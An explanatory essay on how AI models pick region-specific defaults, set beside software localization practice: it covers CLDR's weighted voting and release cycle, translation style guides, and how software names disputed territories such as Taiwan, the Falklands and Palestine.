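# Governing region-specific defaults in AI models: lessons from software localization

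## Defaults that vary by region, in software and in AI models

A default is what a system does when the user has not said what they want. A calendar program, for example, needs a day on which to start the week. Most software takes that day from a shared table of regional conventions, in which the week can start on Monday, Saturday or Sunday, according to Sanity's *Interface LocaleWeekInfo*, a reference page for programmers. A chatbot also needs a default when a user names no country in a question whose answer depends on one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about "unemployment insurance and its coverage". The model may ask which country the user means, compare several countries, explain the subject in general terms, or answer for one country without saying so, which could mean giving American rules to a user in Germany.

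Software companies have long set different defaults for different regions and have built routines for choosing them. AI developers now face a wider set of these choices and have less practice making them.

### The vocabulary of localization

Localization means adapting a product to the language, conventions, law and expectations of a place. It includes more than translation, which is what people often take the word to mean. *Localization vs. Internationalization*, a guide from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, also lists date formats, currency, legal requirements and images that one culture may find insensitive. The list even includes rethinking a product's logic where, for example, accounting practice or the accepted way of teaching differs. Internationalization is the earlier engineering work of designing a product so that others can adapt it easily, for example by keeping regional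 values separate from the program code. W3C compares doing this work late to the Y2K effort, when programmers had to undo two-character year fields that worked only if every year began with "19".

A locale, such as Spanish in Argentina, is a language, usually combined with a region, that carries a set of conventions. Unicode's technical standard for locale data (2026) defines it as an identifier for user preferences "that tend to be shared across significant swaths of the world". W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026) describes these conventions as details that users might find "too tedious to set individually". A locale is therefore a guess at users' preferences that saves them work. Users can correct the guess with an override, a setting that replaces one regional default and leaves the others alone. For example, Diesel's *Enum FirstDay*, another programmers'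 reference, describes a short code that replaces the region's first day of the week with the user's own. Some preferences do not follow language or region. In W3C's example, German speakers may want a list in dictionary order or in phone-book order, and the label "German" does not specify which.

Much of the software industry keeps these values in the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a database run by the Unicode Consortium, which also maintains the standard for the characters that computers display. Unicode describes the project as the data, a specification for using it, and the code that collects and checks it. Contributors from member companies, other organizations and the general public propose values through an online form, the *CLDR Survey Tool*, and vote on them, and a technical committee makes the final decisions for each release. Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft all use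 CLDR, as does every modern operating system and browser. Most of that use is indirect. An application that needs to format a date calls the operating system, which calls a software library, which looks up the pattern in CLDR. Nied (2024), in *How to maintain a terrifying database of translations*, counted 1,067 locale files covering 311 languages, though only 95 languages had reached the project's "modern" level of coverage. Unicode numbers each release because the data changes as borders move, governments and currencies change, and contributors find mistakes.

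The corresponding product in AI is a regional variant, a version or mode of a model whose defaults differ by place. A few exist or are in preparation. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* announced a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported discussions about a variant for the United Arab Emirates. According to Semafor, OpenAI adjusts its existing model with further training because training a new one for each market would cost too much.

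### Five kinds of regional default

Regional defaults differ in what would make one of them right, and it helps to sort them on that basis.

Conventions are the simplest kind of regional default. The date 04/03 means 4 March in London and April 3 in New York. Neither reading is more correct, so the format only has to match what the reader expects. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, put date formats, formality and dietary assumptions in this class and regard matching them as a plain service to the user. They make an exception for units of measure because they consider Imperial units an offence against common sense, so even arbitrary conventions can be disputed. What looks like one convention can also be two. In *Need to split firstDay into firstDay for calendar display*, a request to Unicode's CLDR project, a contributor points out that the first day shown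 on a calendar page can differ from the first day of a business's numbered weeks.

When context is missing, a right answer exists but depends on a fact the user left out. Kazeev and Phan's example is "Is this contract enforceable?", which nobody can answer without knowing which country's law applies. A model's jurisdictional default is the country whose law it assumes when the user names none. A developer can have the model infer the country from the user's internet address, earlier conversation or language, but Kazeev and Phan think asking the user explicitly works best. Medicine has the same problem. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) measured how often a model recommended the emergency room, with 30 responses per condition. Adding one sentence that placed the user in the United States raised the rate for Chinese-language queries from 20% to 96.7%. For English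 queries, the rate rose only from 30% to 40%. That difference could be due to chance, and it is consistent with the model already assuming an American user.

Contested names and borders are different, because knowing more about the user does not resolve the dispute. Software must still choose what to show on a map or in a menu of countries. For these cases, CLDR can store a second approved value, called an alternate form, beside the default, such as "Palestine" beside "Palestinian Territories". Alternate forms also have more routine uses, such as providing a shorter name. The German data for Hong Kong has a long official name meaning "Special Administrative Region Hong Kong" and the short form "Hongkong", and a software maker may use either.

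Value trade-offs arise mostly in advice. For example, a user might ask whether to take a job abroad while an elderly parent needs care. An adviser who gives more weight to family duty will answer differently from one who gives more weight to independence, even if both know all the facts. Kazeev and Phan call it incompetent to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age. They consider a trade-off legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and neither side requires the model to be inaccurate, dishonest, incompetent or unlawful.

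The fifth kind is legal restrictions on content, which are defaults only in a loose sense because users cannot switch them off. Under the European "right to be forgotten", for example, a person can have certain search results about them delisted. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a system to omit something from laws that require it to assert something false. A company can comply with a required omission and disclose it, but if the law requires a false statement, the company must comply or leave the market. OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will tell users, in each affected response, what type of information it has omitted for legal reasons and why.

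One request may involve several kinds of regional default. For example, the answer to a question about leaving a house to one child and not the others depends on the country's inheritance law and on what the family thinks its members owe one another.

### Where software is a good guide, and where it is a weaker one

Defaults in software and AI models are most alike in whom they inconvenience. People whose habits match the default never notice it, and everyone else has to correct it. *The Culture Within* (2026) found this pattern in language models across 75 countries. When prompts described a relevant value but named no country, the models' answers fitted local norms about 20 percentage points more often for the five Anglophone countries than for the other 70. Naming the country cut the gap to between 5.8 and 7.3 points. Users in the other 70 countries therefore had to supply context that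 Anglophone users could leave out, much as a person with the wrong calendar default has to find the setting and change it.

Software defaults and model defaults are less alike when someone tries to change them. A locale field holds one short value, such as "Monday". Anyone can read it, contributors can vote on it, and a correction takes full effect without changing other fields. A model has no such field for most of its assumptions, and often nobody chose them. Kazeev and Phan, for example, regard unstated American legal assumptions as an accident of how developers train and test models.

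Telling a model to behave differently may only partly work. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared models' ordinary English with what they wrote when asked for British English. The request moved the text towards British usage, but much of it often stayed closer to American, especially in formal answers. Spelling and vocabulary are about the closest a model's behaviour comes to a locale field, so this result is discouraging for harder cases. In *The Culture Within*, even when three models had the user's country available and had selected the locally documented behaviour from a list, they produced it in free text only 64.7%, 69.3% and 81.1% of the time. Further training also has limits: *PLURAL* (2026) trained models towards the average values of particular countries, which improved the match, but the adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries.

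The medical study contains a similar warning. Even when every query stated an American location, the rate of emergency-room advice ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. Thirty responses per condition is a small sample, but the confidence intervals for those two languages are far apart.

Semafor notes another difference from software: a model can respond differently to the same request, and users can sometimes talk it out of its restrictions. To set a regional default for a model, a developer usually has to write a rule in prose. OpenAI's rule is that localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Someone then has to judge whether each answer follows the rule, which isn't necessary for a software setting such as "Monday".

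### Three ways to serve people who disagree

When a default depends on a convention or on missing context, a model should usually make a good guess or ask the user. Value trade-offs need a different approach because people in the same place disagree about them. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that a "pluralistic" model might do.

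An Overton-pluralistic model covers every reasonable answer to a question *x* in its response. The set of these answers is the window *W*(*x*), named after the "Overton window", which in political science is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. This approach suits advice, where a single confident answer may sway the user. However, the window is hard to draw, and a careless boundary gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

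A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request. The perspective is set by an attribute, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value. Someone has to decide which attributes to allow, and a broad one such as nationality can lead to stereotyped responses.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If *g* is the population, the model's probability of answering *y* should approximate the share of people in *g* who would answer *y*:

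*P*(model answers *y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*(people in *g* answer *y* | *x*, *g*)

Sorensen and colleagues recommend this for simulating a population or piloting a survey. It suits a general assistant less well, because the assistant would express common but harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and because it is unclear which population a product like ChatGPT should match.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralistic model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping the current access. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would reason from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among the three options, a distributionally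 pluralistic model would give the three answers in those proportions.

In these terms, a regional default for a value trade-off is usually a steerable model in which the product, not the user, sets the attribute. According to *PLURAL*, this creates a dilemma, because a model that defaults to the centre of opinion in a user's country risks stereotyping the user, while one that ignores the country risks erasing real differences between cultures. Presenting the range of views might ease this, but the range would have to suit the place, and Wu and Bodhwani found little research on that. Of the studies that met their criteria, seven steered models by country or region, ten matched the distribution of answers in a country or region, and none tested whether a model covered the range of reasonable views within a country.

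Wu and Bodhwani also insist on asking whose judgements count as the standard. They give the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and another in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences will match the national 50–50 split exactly but be badly wrong about both groups. A regional default can fail in the same way while every national statistic looks right.

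For date formats, CLDR's votes and committee determine whose judgement counts. AI models have no agreed equivalent for deciding who should set the defaults for a place, and within what limits. Kazeev and Phan want a set of rules that no regional variant may change. OpenAI adapts its models within its own published limits. According to OpenAI, governments want systems that they can help to build. The people who will live with the defaults may know best what is customary among them.

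## How CLDR and localization teams decide what is customary

CLDR's contributors use a weighted vote with published thresholds to settle thousands of small questions about usage, such as what Swedish speakers call each country or how they shorten the name of a month. A committee can overrule the result. Companies that translate their own products usually write a style guide instead and ask someone who lives in the country to review the text.

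### One cycle, from submission to release

Unicode usually opens the Survey Tool to contributors once a year. The 2026 cycle produced version 49, released on 22 October, according to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026). That version also changed what CLDR stands for, from "Common Locale Data Repository" to "Common Locale Data & Rules".

The Unicode Consortium's *Opening CLDR Survey Tool early for DDL locales* (December 2025) announced early access to the survey tool for "digitally disadvantaged" languages, which lack full digital support, such as Qʼeqchiʼ, a Mayan language with about 1.3 million speakers. Opening early gives small organizations the extra time they often need.

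For larger languages, major organizations agree to add their data over the same few weeks. The Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool phases* lists five phases in this cycle. In the first, the shakedown, a few invited vetters look for faults in the tool, and the values they enter already count.

The next phase is general submission, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) planned to end on 10 June. In this phase, vetters can propose new values as well as vote on existing ones. Each vetter's worklist in the tool includes items with no value, items with too little support, errors from automatic tests, and items whose English original has changed. Canadian French vetters should start each part after the main French vetters have finished it, which saves work and avoids needless differences.

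Vetting was due to finish on 29 June. In this phase, vetters can no longer add a candidate unless the leading value has triggered an error or a warning, although since version 49 the committee can exempt particular locales from this rule. Vetters can still change their votes, so they spend the time comparing competing values and arguing for them in an online forum.

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Information Hub for Linguists*, every locale had moved to resolution by 7 July. In this phase, the Technical Committee deals with the remaining problems, and vetters can answer its questions but cannot change any value. One kind of problem is a collision, where two items have the same name and a user could not tell them apart in a menu. The committee lets one item keep the name, usually the one people use more. For version 49, Unicode tried to prevent a collision. Samoa and American Samoa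 lie on opposite sides of the International Date Line, so Unicode renamed Samoa's time zone "West Samoa Time" and asked vetters to check that the two time zones had distinct names in their languages.

The tool then becomes read-only, and software makers test the data. During these tests the committee fixes only faults serious enough to delay the release. The Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026) reports that an alpha version of CLDR appeared on 4 September, about a month late, and a beta on 25 September. The final version was one day late. A new version of ICU, the software library through which many products read CLDR, followed five days later.

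### How the votes add up

The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Process* gives each voter a weight that depends mainly on the voter's organization.

| Voter | Weight |
|---|---|
| Technical Committee member, correcting a problem with the committee's approval | 50 |
| Vetter or manager from an organization fully engaged in the committee | 6 |
| Vetter or manager from another recognized organization | 4 |
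| Guest, including every unaffiliated volunteer | 1 |

For each item, an organization counts once, with the weight of its highest-weighted voter. If ten vetters from one organization each have a weight of 4 and all vote for the same value, it gets 4 points, not 40.

When voters from the same organization disagree, the vote of the person at the higher level counts. If they are at the same level, the latest vote counts when the organization is on the committee. For other organizations, the value with the most voters counts. Until version 49, the latest vote counted for these organizations too, so one late voter could override several colleagues.

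The tool adds up the organizations' points, and the value with the most points wins. If two values tie, the one that comes first in Unicode's sorting order wins. Whether the winning value gets into the next release depends on which of four statuses the tool gives it. Let *O* be the winner's points, *N* the runner-up's points (zero if there is none), and *G* the number of organizations that voted for the winner. The tool works down the following table and assigns the status for the first condition that holds.

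| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approved | *O* > *N*, and *O* ≥ 8 in an established locale or *O* ≥ 4 in any other |
| Contributed | *O* > *N*, and either *O* ≥ 4 when the released value's status is below "contributed", or *O* ≥ 2 with *G* ≥ 2 |
| Provisional | *O* ≥ *N* and *O* ≥ 2 |
| Unconfirmed | Anything else |

A file with the name coverageLevels.xml lists the established locales. It also sets thresholds above 8 for some specific items.

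Finally, the tool compares the winning value's status with that of the value in the previous release. If the old value has the better status, it stays. Otherwise, the winner replaces it.

The status also affects what users see. Each software maker can choose the minimum status it accepts, but most ignore provisional and unconfirmed values, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool Guide*.

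Approving a value in an established locale takes 8 points. No organization has more than 6 points in ordinary voting, so none can approve a value there alone, but two organizations with 4 points each reach the threshold exactly. In other locales, a single recognized organization can approve a value.

### Why an existing value is hard to displace

Suppose an established locale abbreviates September as "Sep", with the status "approved", and some vetters want "Sept". One committee organization votes for "Sept" with 6 points, and another recognized organization adds 4. A second committee organization votes for "Sep" with 6 points. "Sept" leads 10 to 6 and exceeds the threshold of 8, so it gets the status "approved" and replaces "Sep". The result would be the same if the losing organization had sent ten vetters instead of one.

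If another organization with 4 points joined the losing side, the score would be 10 to 10. Neither value would then have *O* > *N*, so the best status either could get would be "provisional". "Sep" would stay because its existing status is better.

Suppose that one committee organization votes for "Sept" and nobody votes for "Sep". "Sept" wins by 6 to 0, but it needs 8 to be "approved". It also misses "contributed", because one route to that status requires the old value's status to be below "contributed" and the other requires votes from two organizations. "Sept" is therefore provisional, and "Sep" stays in the release with no votes. Support from unaffiliated volunteers, however many, would raise the score only to 7 to 0, which is still too low to replace "Sep".

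The challenger must therefore win outright and reach a fixed number of points, while an approved value can survive a tie or a complete lack of votes. This protection is much weaker in two situations. Outside the established locales, the same 6 points, or even 4, are enough for approval, so one organization can replace an approved value if nobody defends it. And if the old value was only provisional, a new value with 6 points gets the status "contributed" and replaces it even in an established locale. The Unicode Consortium warns vetters about a similar case, in which three organizations agree that the current value is right but don't vote for it. If a fourth organization then votes for a worse value, that value wins because the current one never got the status "approved".

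Other parts of the tool also favour the existing value. When vetters first log in for a new cycle, the tool automatically restores their old votes, but only those that match the latest release. Anyone who voted for a losing value has to import that vote by hand. To change some items with a particularly broad impact, vetters must flag the item for the committee, justify the change and cite sources. The committee may accept the request, reject it with comments or ask for more information.

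Unicode is cautious mainly because a change to a language's data can appear in thousands of online products and affect almost everyone who uses that language online. Mistakes still get through, and in March 2026 the Unicode Consortium (2026) had to reverse a time format change that had caused compatibility problems on the web. The same release fixed the Swiss French number separator, which had become inconsistent with the other Swiss locales.

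The Unicode Consortium's undated design notes, *Voting*, describe the goal of the voting rules as a balance between stability and flexibility. The rules were meant to prevent "wiki-battles", in which rival editors keep reversing each other's changes, but the notes also acknowledge how frustrating it is to request a fix and see it fail because nobody else looked at it. The vote of 6 to 0 failed in this way, since the rule protects an unexamined mistake as firmly as a good value. According to the notes, approval once required 8 points in every locale, and the lower threshold of 4 for less critical locales came later. The current process document still invites suggestions for improving the formula.

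### What makes a value correct

The votes are supposed to establish what people customarily write, so a vetter who dislikes a popular spelling should still vote for it. In *References*, the Unicode Consortium asks for the most recognizable name in common usage, which is generally not the official one, so English data should have "Switzerland" rather than "Swiss Confederation". It also tells vetters to set aside academic and official standards unless people commonly follow them.

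Customary usage also differs from literal translation. For example, some languages have no concept of a calendar "quarter". For these languages, Unicode advises its vetters to use a phrase that means "three-month period" rather than copy the English word or translate it as a fourth of a year.

Vetters can cite evidence from standards, dictionaries and the style guides of major publications, such as *The Economist*'s for English. Unicode prefers online sources because other vetters can check them more easily. It also lists possible sources, from United Nations pages to Wikipedia, without endorsing any of them. Anyone who wants to change an approved value should explain why in the forum and link to references. For a protected item, the explanation must also be clear to people who do not speak the language, because the committee members who decide may not.

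A national standard is strong evidence of usage, but neither the standard nor the body that wrote it binds CLDR. If people widely follow the standard, CLDR aims to follow it too. If common practice differs from the standard, or if several standards conflict, CLDR can store more than one version under separate labels, as it does with the dictionary and phone-book sort orders for German. Unicode encourages standards bodies to take part and lets them join as liaison members, which gives them access to the committee's mailing list. However, it gives their vetters a weight of 4, less than the 6 it gives vetters from a company that is fully engaged in the committee.

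Customary usage is a sensible standard, but the procedure measures it only indirectly. Unicode expects contributors to speak the language and live in the region, but does not require them to survey other speakers or count examples in published text. "Approved" means that enough organizations agreed. According to the process document, approved data may still contain errors and is "simply the best judgment of the vetters and the committee".

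Relying on a few local vetters is probably good enough for the name of a month, because they can report what nearly everyone writes. It is less reliable where usage differs by age, class or politics, since the vetters may all belong to the same group. The problem would be worse for an AI model's advice about elderly parents, because even well-informed residents would have no single custom to report.

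### What the committee decides without a vote of vetters

The Technical Committee approves each release and can overrule the vote on any specific value. The Unicode Consortium does not limit the grounds for overruling a vote. With the committee's approval, a member can also correct a value within the voting system by casting a vote with a weight of 50. Other committee organizations have 6 points each, so it would take nine of them to outvote one such correction. Without that approval, a member votes at the ordinary weight of their organization.

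The maintainers can directly fix formal faults, such as an extra space at the end of a value, without a vote. Linguistically sensitive items, such as the names of months and territories, should always go through the Survey Tool. The committee can also authorize someone to load a large batch of new data, normally with the status "unconfirmed".

Much regional data lies outside the Survey Tool. Contributors must file a request in a public database to change the rules for alphabetical order or data that does not consist of words, such as whether a country prefers a 12-hour or a 24-hour clock. Version 49 moved Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zambia to the 24-hour clock. For version 50, Unicode plans to change the default week numbering to follow the international standard, and it has warned software makers about the change. The weighted vote does not decide these defaults, so an AI developer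 that adopted CLDR's voting rules would be copying only part of how CLDR works.

The committee once had a larger role in ordinary disputes. Under the 2006 procedure, recorded in the Unicode Consortium's document *CLDR Technical Committee*, an unopposed value needed the support of one expert vetter or of two vetters from different organizations. If vetters disagreed, the committee could choose a value or leave the conflict unresolved. The present formula settles many of these conflicts by arithmetic. Vetters can also open the Survey Tool's "Vote Explainer" to see how the formula produced a particular result, whereas a committee's judgement is harder to trace.

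Google employees now hold both of the committee's offices. Mark Davis, a co-founder of Unicode, is the chair, and Annemarie Apple is the vice-chair. In 2006 Davis was already the chair but worked at IBM, and the vice-chair, Deborah Goldsmith, worked at Apple. Holding both offices gives Google no extra points in the ordinary vote, where its vetters still count once, with a weight of 6. Google's influence is a more reasonable worry in matters that the committee decides itself. The offices alone are not evidence that Google gets its way on those, but they would at least make it easy for Google to be heard.

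### Volunteers, companies and small languages

People who sign up on their own join a special "Unaffiliated" organization as guests. Each organization counts once, at the strength of its strongest voter, so all unaffiliated volunteers together can give a value at most 1 point.

This rule caused trouble for Silesian, a language spoken mainly in southern Poland. Kulik (2023), in *Need help to understand the vetting process*, asked why values stayed unconfirmed after four guests had voted for them. Kulik had assumed that the guests' votes would add up, but learned from a reply that they counted as one. Even a provisional value needs 2 points, so a score of 1 was too low, and more guest votes would not have raised it. To get more weight, the contributors would have had to register as an organization. Registration was open to public agencies, major academic institutions, recognized language authorities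 and similar bodies, to major device makers and software vendors, and to certain members of Unicode.

There is a good case for the rule, even though it looks unfair to volunteers. Anyone can open an account without belonging to an organization, so counting individuals would favor whichever side recruited more people or opened more false accounts. The design notes discuss a similar risk from companies. One proposal would have let committee organizations cast several separate votes in less critical locales, on the ground that two vetters should be enough even if they were colleagues. The notes list "deck-stacking" as the drawback, since a company could have added voters until it won. Agreement between two organizations is also better evidence than agreement between two colleagues, who may be following the same house style.

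According to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Organization*, each organization must, in return for its voting weight, manage its own vetters, settle disputes between them and respond to requests from the committee. Unicode justifies the higher weight of committee organizations by their expertise and coordination in the workings of CLDR and the Survey Tool. However, expertise in the procedure does not necessarily include expertise in a language. A university linguist who signs up alone has a weight of 1, while a company's vetter for the same language has 6.

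The difference can decide a result. Two committee companies have 12 points between them. If two language institutes with 4 points each opposed them, and all the unaffiliated volunteers sided with the institutes, the companies would still win by 12 to 9. If a third institute joined the opposition, the companies would lose by 13 to 12, and the volunteers' single point would break the tie. Local institutions can therefore outvote the companies only if more of them take part, and many languages do not have three such institutions willing to do so.

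Unicode has tried to make this easier for small languages. *CLDR DDL Subcommittee* describes a group that began meeting in June 2023 to help contributors raise the status of their data. Version 49 was the second release with a new process for registering organizations that work on these languages, and several languages benefited. The Adyghe Language and Literature Association helped bring Adyghe and Kabardian up to "basic" coverage, which is enough for a phone to offer a language in its menu. With data from the St. Shenouda Coptic Society, Coptic rose by more than one level, to "moderate".

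Outside the established locales, an organization's 4 points are enough for approval, so a society that registers as an organization can go from having no usable votes to approving its language's data alone. This gives a small community control over its own defaults, but it also removes the check that a second organization provides in larger languages. Speakers who disagree with the society have only the volunteers' single point unless they can register an organization too.

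For languages without active contributors, losing coverage is a bigger problem than losing votes. Each release raises the number of items that a language needs for "moderate" or "modern" coverage, so a language can fall a level even if nobody changes its data. In version 49, Romansh and Tigrinya fell to "moderate", and Faroese, Sardinian and Venetian fell to "basic". Coverage helps determine which languages phones and operating systems support. Unicode also removed from its main data file 94 locales that had not reached "basic". A community with strong views about its own usage will have little influence on CLDR unless someone keeps contributing.

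### Style guides and in-country reviewers

CLDR does not cover most of the text in a commercial product, such as error messages, help pages and advertising. A company that sells the product abroad has to decide for itself what sounds natural there, and it usually settles recurring questions in advance in a style guide. A German guide, for example, would tell translators whether to address users with the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*. Microsoft publishes such guides for dozens of languages, with advice on tone, terminology and punctuation.

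ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second linguist to compare the translation with the original. A further review of the translated text by itself is optional. Many companies give that job to an in-country reviewer, who lives in the market and knows how its customers speak. The reviewer often works in the company's local sales or marketing office and fits the task around other duties. Reviewers may notice that a correct sentence sounds rude or old-fashioned, but they may also rewrite good sentences out of personal taste, so translation companies try to separate corrections of errors from preferences.

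When the reviewer and the client disagree, the client normally decides, because it owns the product and is responsible for the result. Some clients let their local office decide everyday wording but keep control of brand names and legal text. The translation company can object that a change would introduce a mistake or contradict the style guide, but it will usually make the change if the client insists. A careful team then adds the decision to the style guide so that the next translator does not reopen the question.

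This is much quicker than a CLDR cycle, and it can address matters of tone that do not fit in a database field. But it often depends on one reviewer's judgement, and nobody outside the company learns what the reviewer objected to. An AI developer that hired local experts to review a model's defaults would, like the client, be free to accept or ignore their advice.

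## How software names and draws disputed places

Votes on customary usage work well when most voters agree, but badly for the South Atlantic islands that Britain calls the Falklands and Argentina calls the Malvinas. Each name is customary on one side of the dispute and offends many people on the other. Software still has to list the islands in registration forms and label them on maps.

Software makers can choose a name for a disputed place without ruling on who owns it. They can copy an outside authority's list, use the most common name, store a second name for other companies to use, or show both names together. They can retitle a list of countries so that it doesn't imply every entry is a country. They can also show different names and borders to people in different countries. All of these methods can offend or misinform somebody, and some give that person nowhere to complain.

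### Copying the names from ISO 3166

Many lists of countries in software come from ISO 3166, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It gives each place a two-letter code, a three-letter code and a number. The two-letter codes appear in web addresses, such as ".fr" for France. ISO prints a name beside each code, but the standard does not define those names, according to ISO's *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions*. ISO takes them from two United Nations sources, a bulletin of country names and a list of codes for statistics.

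ISO's list names Taiwan "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan has its own elected government, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it. But the People's Republic has held China's seat at the UN since 1971, and Taiwan has no seat. A company that copies ISO's list therefore adopts the UN's position, often without noticing. In an opinion essay, Chng (2025) describes airlines, hotels and event organizers that use "Taiwan, China" in their systems although they have no direct ties to China. Chng reports that many were surprised when told about the label and quickly corrected it.

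Other organizations use the UN's wording because they have to. Humanists International's *A note on UN terminology on this website* explains that the group's UN accreditation requires it to use certain UN terms. In 2017 a UN committee put off considering the group's four-yearly report and asked it to change every "Taiwan" on its website to "Taiwan, Province of China".

In July 2007 Taiwan sued ISO in Geneva, asking the court to make ISO write "Republic of China (Taiwan)". ISO replied that it was following UN practice and disputed Taiwan's right to sue. The first court accepted that Taiwan could sue, but a higher court reversed this in March 2009 because it thought that hearing Taiwan would amount to diplomatic recognition. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court then voted three to two not to take the case, on the ground that a civil court had no authority over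 a political matter. Taiwan's disputed status thus kept the courts from deciding whether ISO's name for it was right.

ISO's label for Taiwan comes mainly from its rule of following the UN. Critics sometimes blame China's membership of ISO, but neither China's standards body nor Taiwan's is among the 15 members of the agency that maintains the country codes. Nine members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States, Iran and Morocco, and six are international organizations such as the Universal Postal Union. The rule of following the UN also leaves out Kosovo, which is not a UN member. Software makers who want to list Kosovo commonly use "XK", from a range of codes that ISO leaves for private use, but ISO warns that such codes are not compatible between organizations.

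A dispute at Fedora, a version of Linux, shows how hard it can be to find anyone responsible for a copied name. In *Official name of Taiwan is wrong*, Julian Groß complained that the software called Taiwan a province of China. Another user saw the same words when choosing a keyboard during installation. A maintainer answered that Fedora only packaged what others supplied, and pointed to the volunteers who maintain a free copy of the ISO codes. Those volunteers apparently treated ISO's website as the official source, and ISO follows the UN.

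An engineer found that a different tool, which takes its names from CLDR, returned plain "Taiwan". One of the installer's programmers replied that the component it used for keyboards offered only the code "TW" or the full ISO name. Groß suggested that Fedora patch its own copy. Only one person in the discussion argued that Taiwan was a province of China. Groß had filed the report against Fedora 35, and a tester closed it in December 2024 because the problem no longer appeared in Fedora 41.

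The volunteers who translated the list into Traditional Chinese had meanwhile called the place "Republic of China", so the same package supported opposite claims in two languages. An English speaker who relied on the list would not have learned that its translators disagreed with it.

There is still a case for copying ISO. A small project has no good way to judge roughly 250 names itself, and following one published list protects it from accusations of picking the names it likes. The codes also cause much less trouble than the names. A programmer can store "TW" and take the displayed name from another source.

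### Choosing another list, or another title for it

WordPress, the web publishing project, changed its source of country names after a complaint in 2019. In *CampTix*, Yuli Yang, who was organizing a WordPress conference in Taipei, reported that the ticket form listed Taiwan as "China, Republic of (Taiwan)". Yang warned that local people might take offence. The entry was also hard to find, since Taiwanese users usually type "T" to reach their country in a menu.

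A developer guessed that the name came from an ISO database, although several other names in the form differed from ISO's. Another list in the conference software did contain "Taiwan, Province of China". The developers considered correcting that entry by hand and using the list everywhere, but they chose CLDR's names after noting that Drupal, another web publishing system, had already switched to CLDR for political reasons and ease of use. Existing conference sites kept their old lists in some places because changing them might have caused data loss.

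Moving to CLDR solves the problem for Taiwan, but it also changes names that nobody complained about. ISO lists Palestine as "Palestine, State of" because the UN uses that name, whereas CLDR's English default is "Palestinian Territories". A company that changes lists to satisfy its Taiwanese users may therefore offend its Palestinian users.

*Mozilla Internationalization Policy on Country/Region Names*, a draft by Timdream, proposed that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, keep ISO's list with as few changes as possible. To take effect, the policy needed consensus on a mailing list and the approval of Mitchell Baker, then Mozilla's leader. It would have required products to title such a list "Countries or Regions", so that including a place did not amount to recognizing it as a country. Taiwan would have appeared as "Taiwan", with nothing added. The policy would have barred products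 from putting flags or maps beside the entries, but it would have let them avoid the list by having people type their own answer.

Retitling the list takes almost no effort and does not single out any place, because France and Taiwan appear under the same title. But it does not settle which name to print or which places to include. Under the draft, products were not to add or remove entries, so Kosovo would still have been missing.

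The draft also made an exception for national law. If a translated name would break the law where a contributor lived, the translation could depart from the policy, as long as the change affected only the part of the world where that law applied. Volunteers would not have had to choose between Mozilla's rules and their country's law, but readers in that country might not have known that Mozilla used a different name elsewhere.

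### CLDR's instructions for five disputed names

Unicode CLDR usually chooses names by customary usage, and its *Country/Region (Territory) Names* adds specific instructions for politically sensitive places. It divides alternate names into "short" forms, which are usually less formal, and "variants", which may suit a particular context.

| Place | English default | English alternate | Instructions to translators |
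|---|---|---|---|
| Falkland Islands | Falkland Islands | Falkland Islands (Islas Malvinas) | Default: use the customary name, which may correspond to either "Falkland" or "Malvinas". Alternate: give both, with the more customary one first. |
| Palestine | Palestinian Territories | Palestine | Default: include a word like "territories". Alternate: use the most customary name, normally without "Occupied", "Territories", "West Bank" or "Gaza". |
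| Hong Kong | Hong Kong SAR China | Hong Kong | Default: add an abbreviation for "Special Administrative Region of the People's Republic of China". Alternate: use the common name alone. |
| Myanmar | Myanmar (Burma) | Myanmar | Default: give both names, with "Burma" in parentheses. Alternate: use "Myanmar" alone. |
| North Macedonia | North Macedonia | None since 2019 | Use the new name. The old alternate combined "Macedonia" with an abbreviation for "Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". |

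Of these five entries, only the Falklands entry leaves the default name entirely to custom. A Spanish translator can enter "Islas Malvinas" and an English translator "Falkland Islands", and nobody has to reconcile the two. The alternate gives both names, but one has to come first, with the other in parentheses.

For Hong Kong and Palestine, translators must include words in the default name that people often leave out in conversation, and the plain name is available only as the alternate. "Hong Kong SAR China" correctly states the city's legal status, though few residents would use it in an address. "Palestinian Territories" avoids calling Palestine a state, which will seem cautious to some readers and insulting to others, since most UN members recognize it as one.

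Myanmar's entry shows both "Myanmar" and "Burma" by default. The choice between them has been political since 1989, when the military government changed the country's English name and many of its opponents kept saying "Burma". Unicode lets translators drop the second name if their language does not customarily use it or has the same word for both.

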